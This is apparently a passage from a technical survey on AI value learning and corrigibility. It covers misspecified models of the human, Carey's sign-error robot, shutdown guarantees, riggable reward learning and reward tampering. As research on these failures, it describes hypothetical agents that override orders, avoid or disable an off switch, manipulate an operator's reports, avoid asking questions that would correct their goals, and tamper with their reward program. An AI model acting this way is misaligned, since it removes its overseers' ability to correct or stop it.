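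The conditions are hard to meet. With three shapes and two moves, at least two shapes would have to share a signal, and no single block could identify one house among the 10^400 that AssistanceZero considers. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave partial signals to future work. Their experiments are calculations on the two-shape game across a range of priors and levels of human rationality. The standard robot's belief levels off at 2b/(1 + b), while the new robot's approaches 1. No people took part, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show that anyone would signal this way.

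### If she isn't signalling

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already examined what happens when a robot wrongly assumes that a person is teaching it. They call a person literal if she just pursues her objective and pedagogic if she chooses moves that teach the robot that objective. They label a robot the same way, according to which kind of person it assumes she is. In their example, a robot watches someone to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is as likely to take the pavement as the grass, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A pedagogic robot that sees someone on the pavement therefore concludes that the grass is forbidden, which may be wrong if the person is literal.

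They prove that in any game where both players share the payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. The literal robot does no worse with the pedagogic person than with the literal one, because the pedagogic person has adapted her moves to it. With the literal person, no robot does better than the literal robot, which is designed for her.

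The block game shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the prior of 0.2 is accurate, so one person in five wants the wide shape. This is how often each robot builds the wrong one:

| | Standard (literal) robot | Signal-reading (pedagogic) robot |
|---|---|---|
| She signals | 20% | 0% |
| She acts as if alone | 20% | 40% |

The standard robot fails everyone who wants the wide shape and nobody else. The signal-reading robot fails half of the literal people who want the tall shape, because half of them happen to start at the side. On average, the signal-reading robot does better only if more than half of all people signal. If one person in ten wants the wide shape, that share has to exceed 78%. The remedy therefore needs the most people to signal when the robot's prior is most lopsided, which is also when the standard robot most needs fixing.

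Milli and Dragan tested the robots on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal. Each of three colours was either harmless or took away two points, so a robot had to infer which of eight possible sets of rules applied. Some participants earned points only for their own route. The others were told that a learner would watch them and that the learner's later points would count towards their bonus. The pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with the first group than the literal robot was with the second. Even with the second group, who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal one, though not significantly.

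One reason is that people who try to teach don't all do it the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's barely changed. This explains only part of the gap, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a mixture of the two models predicted people's moves much better but did not help it infer the rules. Inference depends on comparing goals, and a model can predict well what people do under each goal but still compare the goals poorly.

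Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a signal-reading robot responds more to what people do, and so gives them more control, whether or not the model is accurate. In the block game, it does give more control to someone who knows the convention. She can get either shape from the signal-reading robot, but she can't get the wide shape from the standard one, whatever she knows. However, Milli and Dragan measured what people achieve without learning a convention, and found that the literal robot did better. The case for a signal-reading robot is therefore strongest when it works with the same person repeatedly. If she wanted the tall shape and got the wide one because she started at the side, she could learn to start at the top next time.

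### How correctable the robot is

The title of the 2026 paper calls the new robot corrigible because the person can get either shape regardless of what the robot believed at the start, as long as it gave neither shape a probability of zero. This is narrower than Soares's sense of the word, in which a system doesn't resist changes to its own design. Nothing in the block game gives the robot a reason to accept a new model of the human or to leave an off switch alone.

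Even the narrower claim assumes that she never gives the wrong signal. Suppose she does so with probability e and the robot allows for this. As in the off-switch game, it overrules her when its confidence in the tall shape, 1 − b, is greater than her reliability, 1 − e. A robot that follows her signal whatever its starting belief has to set e to zero.

That assumption causes a problem in longer projects. It corrects a belief that changes too little, but can produce one that no longer changes at all. After one signal, the robot gives the wide shape a probability of exactly 1, and Bayes' rule cannot lower it afterwards. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's proof, the rest of the game proceeds as if the robot had known the goal all along. If her hand slipped, or she changed her mind halfway through, the robot would keep pursuing the goal it had inferred from one block.

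A designer could set e to 0.01 instead. Starting from 0.2, the robot would reach 0.96 after a block at the side. It would make the same next move, but could still change its conclusion if later moves were evidence against it. However, a single signal would not convince it of any shape to which it had given less than a 1% chance. No value of e lets the robot both respond to every first signal and recover from a mistaken one.

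### When nothing explains the behaviour

Fisac and colleagues at Berkeley had earlier worked on a different remedy, which makes the robot less confident when its human model fits badly. The noisily rational model includes a number for how reliably people act on their preferences. (In these papers a high value means few mistakes, the reverse of β in the earlier sections.) Designers usually fix that number in advance. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot estimate it from behaviour and treat it as a measure of confidence in its own model.

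They applied this to a small drone flying through a room where someone is walking. If she heads straight for a place the drone expects, its confidence rises and it predicts a narrow path. If she swerves around spilled coffee the drone doesn't know about, its confidence falls and it predicts a wider range of movements. In simulations based on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, the drone generally kept further from a person avoiding the spill than drones with fixed high or low confidence. It also reached its destination sooner.

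An ordinary posterior can't provide this warning, because it only compares the candidates with one another. Suppose someone's path has a probability of one in a thousand under one destination and one in a hundred thousand under the only other. With equal priors, Bayes' rule gives the first destination 99%, even though neither explains the path well. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, observed this with a simulated robot arm that helps a person steer it from a keyboard. When the person steered towards a target the robot didn't know, its belief in one of the known targets quickly went to 1. A robot that shared control according to that belief would have taken over completely. But confidence in every known target stayed low, so their robot left the person in control. It then asks for demonstrations and adds the new goal to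 its candidate set. This makes the set more open than Dewey's, though the designers still choose the threshold for adding to it.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, used the same idea to learn preferences. Their robot arm carried a cup of coffee and could consider three features: efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they kept the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right preference. When they kept it away from their own bodies, a preference the robot had no feature for, its confidence was generally low and its belief stayed spread over all the candidates. A robot in that state can stop and ask, or disregard the input. In another study, twelve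 people pushed the moving arm to correct it. A robot that discounted corrections that its features explained poorly learned fewer things the people hadn't meant to teach. It did about as well as an ordinary learner when it had the relevant feature.

A measure of fit would not have prevented the block-building robot's mistake. Placing a block at the side is a good move for either shape, so her behaviour doesn't suggest that the model is wrong. Bobu and colleagues found a similar failure when the people guiding the arm started from a different position. Some people who were protecting themselves from the coffee also happened to keep the cup away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. In the other demonstrations, which ignored the laptop, its confidence stayed low. A measure of fit can't resolve ambiguous behaviour, because that takes more varied evidence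 or a better way to interpret signals.

A confidence-aware robot could still give the person a way to stop it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave out moves that make no sense for either shape, such as putting a block far away from the others, and they note that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence and not act. Their result that she cannot prevent the wrong shape therefore applies only if she is limited to the two sensible moves. She could make a senseless move instead, and then finish the wide shape herself if she had another block.

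Bobu and colleagues point out that when the robot's confidence is low, their method cannot distinguish a missing goal from a wrong assumption about how people pursue their goals. When they asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula gave the best score for lowering it at once. A single person's demonstration therefore looked like a poor attempt at a goal the robot already knew, and the robot needed all twelve demonstrations to identify the preference clearly. Asking the person what she wants is sensible in either case, but adding a new goal to the robot's list would help only if one was missing.

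## A sign error in the reward model: when the truth is not among the candidates

One wrong character in a robot's program can leave the true goal off its list of candidates. Carey builds a series of small games around such a mistake. The robot is unsure about one number in its reward formula, as a value learner should be, but is certain of the formula itself. In one case in ten, the formula has a plus sign instead of a minus.

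### A plus for a minus

The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, and the human tells it which one she wants before it moves. The faulty robot uses 2 + 52θ as the value of the risky action instead.

| | Safe action | Risky action, true value | Risky action by the faulty formula |
|---|---|---|---|
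| θ = 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| θ = 1 | 1 | −50 | 54 |

Both robots assume that she gives the best order at least 99% of the time and otherwise picks one at random. A robot with the right formula treats her order as strong evidence about θ and follows it. The faulty robot expects more than 1 from the risky action whatever θ is, so it takes that action regardless of what she says. It also can't learn from her, because its formula implies that nobody would order the safe action on purpose. It must treat such an order as a random slip, which is equally likely for both values of θ.

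The formula is wrong 10% of the time, and θ is 1 in half of those cases. The loss of 50 therefore occurs 5% of the time and contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the expected value is negative whatever orders she gives, and it is −1.05 with the best orders.

Carey then adds an off switch. Once the robot has started on the risky path, the human can still order it to shut down, which is worth 0. The faulty robot calculates that continuing is worth either 2 or 54, so it carries on and the −2.5 remains. This robot is as uncertain about θ as it should be, but unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it assigns zero probability to its action being worse than shutdown.

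In another version, the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order regardless of its formula. The human can order the safe action and, if the robot starts on the risky path anyway, order it to shut down. A robot with the right formula earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. She can give these orders without considering θ.

The gain is lost if the robot can avoid the situation in which the order applies. By the faulty formula, the robot would lose 2 or 54 by shutting down, so it has a reason to take a route on which the human cannot give the order. Carey tries to remove this reason by changing the rewards. A large reward for shutting down makes a robot with the right formula shut down too, which doesn't benefit the human. Compensating the robot for what it loses by shutting down works if avoiding the switch has some small drawback, but fails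 if avoiding it has some small benefit, such as letting the robot use the switch's parts for something else.

The negative totals depend on the chosen figures. If the sign error had a 5% chance instead of 10%, the first game would have a value of about 0.2. But the faulty robot would still ignore her completely, and a larger possible loss would make the total negative again.

### Why the earlier theorems do not apply

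Milli and colleagues' theorem about overriding orders and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch result both assume a correct posterior. The faulty robot has the right prior over θ and follows Bayes' rule, but it applies both to the wrong reward formula. It calculates that the risky action is worth 28 on average and that overriding an order for the safe action therefore gains 27. If θ is 1, the human actually loses 51.

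Carey notes that a wrong prior, or a wrong rate for discounting future rewards, could cause the same trouble. To be sure of deferring when it should, the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. This is a demanding condition for an off switch to depend on, since people want one mainly for when their other precautions have failed.

### How evidence favours a false candidate

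The faulty robot's beliefs never changed. In other cases the evidence does distinguish between the candidates, although all of them are false, and the agent can become almost certain of one. The statistician Robert Berk showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966) that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up confined to a set of candidates that depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution of the data.

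*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) states the theorem for a finite list of candidates and independent observations. The posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to the truth, where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(truth ‖ candidate) = Σₓ truth(x) · ln[truth(x) / candidate(x)]

Here x runs over the possible observations. The divergence is zero if the candidate gives every observation its true probability, and it grows as the candidate predicts worse. After n typical observations, the odds of candidate P against candidate Q are approximately

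prior odds × exp(n · [D(truth ‖ Q) − D(truth ‖ P)])

A small constant difference in distance therefore produces odds that grow exponentially.

Suppose a kitchen robot regularly asks someone whether she wants tea or coffee. She takes tea in the mornings and coffee in the afternoons, so she picks tea half the time. The robot does not track the time of day and considers only two possibilities. Either she prefers coffee and picks tea 20% of the time, or she prefers tea and picks it 70% of the time. The robot initially considers these equally likely.

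Each tea multiplies the odds that she prefers tea by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each coffee multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so one of each multiplies them by 1.3125. After 100 typical choices, 50 of each, the odds are 1.3125⁵⁰, or about 800,000 to 1. The 70% candidate has a divergence of 0.087 from the truth and the 20% candidate has a divergence of 0.223, and exp(100 × 0.136) is again about 800,000. Both candidates are false, but the robot is now practically certain that she prefers tea and may start bringing it to her in the afternoons without asking.

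The posterior doesn't show the misfit that the previous section's confidence-aware robots measure. If she really picked tea 70% of the time, the chance of 50 or fewer teas in 100 choices would be less than 1 in 10,000. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* describes an agent that becomes more confident as its model fits worse. Suppose the robot's two candidates are that she picks tea 30% or 70% of the time, and she picks tea 20 times in a row. The odds for 70% rise to about 23 million to 1. With each choice, the robot becomes more confident that she will choose coffee 30% of the time in future, although it has never seen her choose coffee.

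False certainty can develop slowly. In an example from the same work, the true frequency is two thirds and the candidates are four fifths and one half. Four fifths is only slightly closer to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the odds in its favor are little more than 2 to 1 after 100 typical observations, and about 2,700 to 1 after 1,000.

Berk also warns in the abstract that several candidates may remain and that the posterior need not settle on one of them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, give an example with candidates of 20% and 80% and a true frequency of 50%. The candidates are equally far from the truth, so an even split of choices would leave the odds at 1 to 1. But there is about a 37% chance that 100 choices will split 55 to 45 or more unevenly, and a 55–45 split gives one candidate odds of about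 a million to one over the other. Later choices can reverse the lead, so the agent may be nearly certain of each candidate at different times.

Berk's theorem assumes that the learner doesn't influence its data, but an assistant usually does. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the result to learners whose actions affect what they see. Their beliefs concentrate on the candidates that fit best given the actions they have taken so far. If the kitchen robot stops offering a choice in the afternoons, it will see only her morning choices, which all support its mistake.

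### Broader priors and what they cost

An obvious remedy is to add more candidates to the list, and sometimes giving the true one a very small probability is enough. Suppose the faulty robot in Carey's first game had given just 1% to the formula with a minus sign. An order for the safe action makes sense only if the sign is minus and θ is 1, a combination with a prior of 0.5%. In every other case the order is a slip, which has a probability of at most 0.5%. Because these two probabilities are about equal, after one order the robot thinks it at least 50% likely that the risky action would be worth −50 to her. It then expects no more than −11 from that action and follows her order.

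The kitchen robot would also benefit from giving a 1% prior to "picks tea half the time". After the same 100 choices, that candidate would be more than 100 times as probable as the 70% one. The robot would then know that something was wrong with its picture of a tea drinker, but not that it should bring tea in the morning and coffee in the afternoon, because learning that requires a feature for the time of day.

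A broad prior contains more candidates, but the set is still fixed, and so is the model of the human that the agent uses to interpret orders as evidence. A broad prior protects against a mistake only if the designers included the correct alternative. Carey objects that nobody can compute with all possible worlds and value functions, so programmers will have to use approximations, which would have to be free of bugs and leave the robot able to learn whatever becomes important later. In Carey's example from an earlier section, the robot confused two actions in its own records, and adding more reward functions would not have corrected that.

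There are also statistical difficulties. In the example with candidates of 20% and 80%, allowing every frequency in between solves the problem. But according to Grünwald and van Ommen, learning as fast as with a correct model generally requires a set of candidates that contains every mixture of its members, which is impractical even for ordinary regression. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proves a version of Berk's result for very large collections of candidates, but only under extra conditions. When Grünwald and van Ommen simulated a regression problem where the noise varied but the candidates assumed it was constant, the posterior moved towards increasingly complicated models that predicted badly, even though the candidates had included a much better one from the start.

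They recommend slowing the learning by raising each likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1. With η = 0.1, the kitchen robot's 100 observations would give odds of about 4 to 1 instead of 800,000 to 1. This changes the updating rule but not the candidate set. Slower learning gives the person more time to notice the error, but with any fixed η above zero, the robot will still eventually become certain that she prefers tea. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data, and in their simulations this gave much better predictions when the model was wrong.

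Extra candidates can also make evidence ambiguous. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* reports a result by Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz that applies to the kitchen. Suppose the robot expects people to choose the drink they prefer between 65% and 75% of the time, and spreads a tiny probability evenly over all other rates from 0 to 100%. If she picks tea 70% of the time, the robot becomes nearly certain that she prefers it. If she picks tea 90% of the time, the robot learns nothing about her preference, however long it watches. She might prefer tea and choose it 90% of the time, or prefer coffee and choose it only 10% of the time. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, and the robot began by thinking them equally likely. The designers can break the tie by assuming that people usually choose what they like. This would narrow the human model again, but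 it seems reasonable here.

### A small module outside the learned values

Carey prefers a safeguard that would still work if the prior, the formula and the list of actions all contained serious errors. A small, simple module would watch for shutdown commands, and engineers could check its code rigorously. The module must be able to override the rest of the system, which must have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it and should have a small incentive to keep it.

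Such a module fixes the response to a single order and leaves the goals open to learning. Engineers could plausibly verify a few hundred lines of code, but nobody can verify a theory of what people want. However, the requirements about incentives concern the rest of the system, which acts on the learned values. Carey's robot that avoids its switch has a working override and a reason to keep everyone from using it. Carey thinks a value learner could meet all the requirements, but doesn't give a design. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead proposes a way to modify a goal so that an agent pursuing it accepts updates. The method applies to any goal, whereas the off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to maximise a human's utility.

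### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work out when the power to shut an agent down is enough to protect people. Their main example is a chatbot that earns reward for keeping a user talking. It could talk her out of leaving, or open a new window after she closes the old one. They define three conditions:

- **Obedience.** The agent, along with any helpers it has created, shuts down whenever the human asks, even in situations where she would not normally ask.
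- **Vigilance.** She asks for a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue would be worse for her on average.
- **Caution.** Shutting the agent down would leave her no worse off, on average, than a neutral level of 0. This stops an agent from making itself so indispensable that she dare not switch it off.

Together these guarantee that the agent does her no harm on average. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, she asks the agent to stop and it does, so it continues only when that is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which has a value of at least 0 by caution.

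This proof doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs, so it also applies to an agent with a sign error. The hard-coded robot in Carey's game meets the conditions if the human orders a shutdown whenever the risky action would reduce her utility by 50. A robot that can bypass the switch fails the obedience condition, because her order no longer leads to a shutdown.

Carey and Everitt also identify conditions under which a CIRL agent shuts down when it should. The agent must know the human's values from its observations, control its own shutdown and know everything she has observed, and she must never request a shutdown needlessly. They then show how the agent can fail if its model of the human is wrong. In their example, an operator wants one of three things and reports which. The agent can first manipulate her, and its model predicts exactly how this will distort her reports, so it expects to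 gain by manipulating her and then correcting for the distortion. If she reacts differently, it chooses wrongly and scores −2/3 on average, which is worse than shutting down. An agent that does what she asks without manipulating her scores 2/3 whichever model of her is right.

This approach fixes limits on what the agent may do and lets it pursue any goal within them. But vigilance and caution are both defined in terms of what is actually good for the human, and Carey and Everitt admit that designers who could calculate that could simply build an agent to maximise it. They suggest partial substitutes that don't require a full account of her values. AI advisers could debate the agent's plans in front of her to help her stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could make the agent more cautious. The guarantee holds only if she is certain to be vigilant, so Carey and Everitt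 expect some existing methods to fall short.

Obedience doesn't depend on her values, but the designers still have to say what counts as shutting down. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network could be dangerous, and it would achieve little if the system had already passed its work to other agents.

### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi puts the protection into the agent's objective. The deference function has the largest weight of the five mentioned earlier. In the single-round game, it gives +1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if the agent acts without approval or switches itself off. The next function penalises any change in whether the agent expects the off switch to work. A third gives +1 only if everything the agent has told the human is true, and a fourth penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve a range of other aims.

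Suppose an agent of this kind has Carey's faulty formula as its task function, with a weight of 250 on deference and 1 on the task. If the human would refuse permission, the agent loses up to 54 points on the task by waiting but gains 500 points for deference. It therefore waits, the human refuses, and the sign error does no harm. The agent will wait whatever its task function is, provided the designers also choose suitable weights for the functions in between and have a correct upper limit on what the task could be worth.

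This fixes how objectives are weighed and what the four safety functions mean, but leaves the task to be learned. Nayebi shows that waiting for permission is not enough to make an agent beneficial, because a person may approve a harmful plan. The proof that the human benefits therefore assumes vigilance and caution, as Carey and Everitt define them.

Nayebi also allows for safety functions that the agent has learned imperfectly. The bound on the probability of a violation grows in proportion to the errors in the functions and in the agent's planning, and it shrinks as the designers widen the gaps between the weights. But the bound is useful only while those errors are small. A sign error in the deference function would make the agent prefer to act without permission, and the function's large weight would strengthen that preference.

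Programmers are more likely to catch that mistake than one in a formula for human welfare. In the single-round game, the deference function only has to distinguish waiting from acting and switching off, and an engineer can check each case by hand. Checking is harder in the language models for which Nayebi suggests the scheme, because they would have to estimate deference, truthfulness and impact from data. Tampering is another risk, and Nayebi proves that no program can decide whether every agent that might have been altered will ever break the safety rules. Checking a limited number of steps is feasible, however, so operators could audit an agent repeatedly while it runs.

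## A child asking for career advice: why the learning process may need to be fixed

The drone in the first section could look for the customer's car, but it could not change where the customer was. Many learning processes are less secure because the agent's behaviour affects what people tell it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what can go wrong when an agent learns its goal and pursues it at the same time.

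In this example, a child is choosing between two careers, banker and doctor. The child asks one parent, adopts whichever career that parent names, and never reconsiders. Banking is the easier goal to satisfy, so a child who wants to be a banker scores 10 and a child who wants to be a doctor scores 1. The child judges each plan by the goal it will have after asking. An agent has to judge plans this way to learn willingly, as in the drone example, but here it also gives the child a reason to care which goal it learns.

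### Three pairs of parents

Whether the child can exploit this depends on what it believes about its parents. Suppose it knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor". It can then choose its career by choosing which parent to ask, so it asks its mother and scores 10 instead of 1. This learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent's actions can shift the expected outcome. Armstrong and colleagues remark that it isn't really learning.

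Now suppose the child has no idea what either parent will say, and the parents' answers are independent. Whichever parent it asks, it has a 50% chance of becoming a banker. The process is unriggable, because no action changes the expected outcome. In the third case, the child knows that its parents agree but not which career they favour. The chance is again 50%, but the child now learns a fact that was already true before it asked, so the process is uninfluenceable.

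| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" if it asks its mother | Chance if it asks its father | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, on either career | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

The last two rows contain the same percentages, so their averages are the same. They differ in the worlds where the parents disagree. In the second row, these worlds make up half of the possibilities, and in each of them the child's choice of parent determines its goal.

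Formally, a process is uninfluenceable if some rule assigns a goal (or a probability for each goal) to every possible world, and the agent learns its goal only by learning which world it is in:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

Here R is a candidate reward function, μ is a possible world, and h is everything the agent has done and observed. The agent's actions can change its evidence about μ, but not the rule that links μ to R.

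No such rule fits the parents who answer independently. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks its mother, it becomes certain of "banker" without knowing what its father would have said, so the rule would have to assign "banker" to this world. But if the child asks its father instead, it becomes certain of "doctor", so the rule would have to assign "doctor" to the same world too.

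### Questions asked and avoided for the wrong reasons

Armstrong and colleagues turned the story into a small simulation. A robot stands in a four-by-three grid. Its father is one square to the west, its mother two squares to the east, a pile of money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. Reaching the money gives a reward of 10 under the banker goal, and reaching the stethoscope gives a reward of 1 under the doctor goal. Every step subtracts 0.1 from the reward under both goals. If the robot asks nobody, it stays evenly split between the goals.

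Armstrong and colleagues trained the robots by trial and error, with 1,000 runs for each set of beliefs. The standard robot adopts the first answer it hears. A second robot pursues whatever goal the mother would name if asked, which the researchers take to be the correct goal.

| What the parents would say | What the standard robot does | Its score by its own reckoning | Its true score | Score of the second robot |
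|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is a separate coin toss | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, on either career | Asks the father, then follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard robot already knows what its mother will say, but only her actual answer can change its goal. If it went straight to the money, half the weight in its goal would still be on being a doctor when it arrived, and it would score 4.9 by its own calculation. It therefore walks five steps instead of one so that it can ask her first. The extra steps lower its score by 0.4 whichever goal is right.

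In the second row, the robot avoids asking its parents. Either of them would tell it to become a doctor, and it could then score at most 0.7. If it doesn't ask, it can still count the money at half its value. The robot's own score of 4.9 doesn't show the problem, because it averages over two goals, one of which the robot could have ruled out.

The robot in the third row asks the father because he is nearer. When he agrees with the mother, it earns 5.2 on average, and when he doesn't, it fetches the wrong object and earns −0.3, for an overall average of 2.45. This figure depends on the mother being right. If the father were right instead, the robot would earn 5.2. The designers cared which parent the robot asked, but they gave it a learning process that allowed it to ask either.

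Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, had already described an agent that avoids asking. The agent is evenly split between valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It can also ask first which of the two values is right. If it judges the results by its present mixture of values, asking scores 1 and not asking scores 1.5, so it doesn't ask, which is the same mistake the drone makes. If it uses the values it will have later, asking scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so it asks.

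But suppose it has worked out from earlier conversations that the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split and values three deaths at 1.5, so it doesn't ask and kills three people. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would ask, even if it had to give up some utility to get the answer.

Armstrong's remedy is a condition he calls "conservation of expected ethics". Whatever the agent does, the probability it expects to give each goal later must equal the probability it gives that goal now. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must therefore value cake already, whether or not it asks. Bayes' rule guarantees this for ordinary beliefs, as in the household robot example, but not for a hand-written instruction such as "adopt the career your parent names", so designers have to build the condition in.

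### Losing under every candidate goal

A riggable learning process can make an agent choose an action that is worse under every goal it might have. For example, the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", but now asking its mother lowers its reward by 1 under either goal, from 10 to 9 for banker and from 1 to 0 for doctor. The child still asks her, because that gives it the banker goal and a reward of 9, while asking its father gives it the doctor goal and a reward of 1.

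Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it, and that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its rewards would make the agent do it. Relabelling replaces the goals with others that have different payoffs but keeps the way answers select goals. Subtracting 1 for asking the mother is one example.

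So if an agent with a riggable process behaves sensibly, it does so because of its particular payoffs. A designer who tests the process with one set of goals can't rely on that test when using the process with another. The theorem proves that every riggable process has at least one harmful relabelling, but it doesn't establish how common they are.

### Why being unriggable is not enough

Suppose a coin toss decides which colour an agent will play in a chess game. If the coin lands heads, the agent plays white and its goal is for white to win. If it lands tails, the agent plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the sides, so that it wants its opponent to win. The chance of ending up with the goal "white wins" is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is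 much easier than winning. Against an equal opponent, it might win only half of its games when trying to win, but it could lose nearly all of them on purpose.

Ryan Carey described the distinction in a comment on Armstrong (2020), *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. The agent's actions have no effect on an unriggable process on average, but they have no effect on an uninfluenceable process in any individual case. Similarly, a drug that cures half of its patients and makes the other half equally ill has no average effect, but it still harms half of the people who take it.

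Armstrong had described a similar problem in 2015. Suppose the agent choosing between cakes and deaths doesn't yet know which is easy, though it will find out before it acts. Without more information, it will do three of whichever is easy, for an expected score of 1.5. Now a reliable source offers to tell it that the moral option is the hard one. Listening would lower its expected score to 1, so it refuses. The probability that cake is right is one half whether it listens or not, so the agent satisfies the condition on averages but still avoids learning the truth.

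His stronger condition applies to every fact separately:

E[P(U is right | fact, action)] = P(U is right | fact)

This condition rules out the swap in the chess game, because given that the coin lands heads, the swap changes the probability that white should win from 1 to 0. Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to design an agent that satisfies the condition, and that the condition may be too strong to be useful unless designers restrict the facts it covers.

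Armstrong and colleagues find that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of possible worlds, that gives the agent the same expected goal after every history and so leads to the same best behaviour. In the example of the parents who answer independently, the correct goal under this uninfluenceable process is an even mixture of banker and doctor if they would disagree. If both would say "banker", the correct goal is 1.5 times the banker goal minus half the doctor goal, and the reverse if both would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother averages the goals in the two remaining worlds and gets exactly the banker goal, as before.

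This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the equivalence is about how the agent behaves and may depend on goals that nobody holds. No parent wants a child to value banking one and a half times over and to lose points for medicine. In the chess game, the equivalence requires worlds in which the way the coin lands depends on whether the agent made the swap. If designers know that coins don't work like that, the swap remains a way of influencing the goal.

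### What would have been in the envelope

Bostrom's sealed envelope is uninfluenceable because someone wrote the message before the agent started. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions of this kind. "Maximise the reward that was written in this envelope an hour ago" leaves the agent nothing to manipulate. "Maximise the reward that will be written in this envelope in an hour's time" is highly riggable, since the agent can write the message itself. The third instruction is to maximise the reward that would have been written in an hour's time if nobody had turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but doing so gives it no information about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

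The same method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Designers choose a default policy, a fixed way for the agent to behave. In each possible world, the correct goal is whatever the original process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. The second robot in the simulation has a default policy of walking east until it reaches its mother, so its goal is what she would have said. It can learn her answer in other ways, and when it knows that its parents agree, it asks its father because he is nearer.

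The designers have to settle a lot in advance. If they had chosen walking west as the default, the father's answer would have been the correct one, and the robot could not have learned that this was a mistake. They also have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms a machine can apply to the world. Armstrong and colleagues say this could require solving the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to refer to things. The agent also has to predict correctly what people would have said in a situation that never happened.

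A counterfactual goal can also exclude the corrections that people most want to make. Suppose engineers see a working robot frighten the neighbours' children and decide to change its goal. If the robot had stood by the door, as it does by default, it would have frightened nobody and the engineers would have changed nothing. Under the counterfactual goal, their correction therefore doesn't affect what the robot should do.

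### Rocks and diamonds

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies the same difficulty for agents that can reach the program that computes their reward. In its grid world, an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program's settings itself by stepping on two special squares.

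Everitt and colleagues work out what an optimal agent of each of five designs would do:

| How the agent judges its plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| By whatever reward will come in | Changes the settings to reward both, then collects rocks and diamonds |
| By its present reward function, foreseeing that a change would alter its later actions | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
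| By its present reward function, ignoring that its later actions may change | Neither avoids the user nor touches the settings, and collects diamonds once corrected |
| By the reward the user intends, treating the user's input as evidence | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| By the reward the user would have set if the agent had followed a safe default | Predicts the correction and collects diamonds |

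The agent in the second row protects a mistaken goal, just as the fully updated agent protects its meta-goal. The agent in the third row accepts the correction because its planning ignores how the change will affect its later behavior. But it also has no incentive to seek the correction, and might never receive it if reaching the user required a detour.

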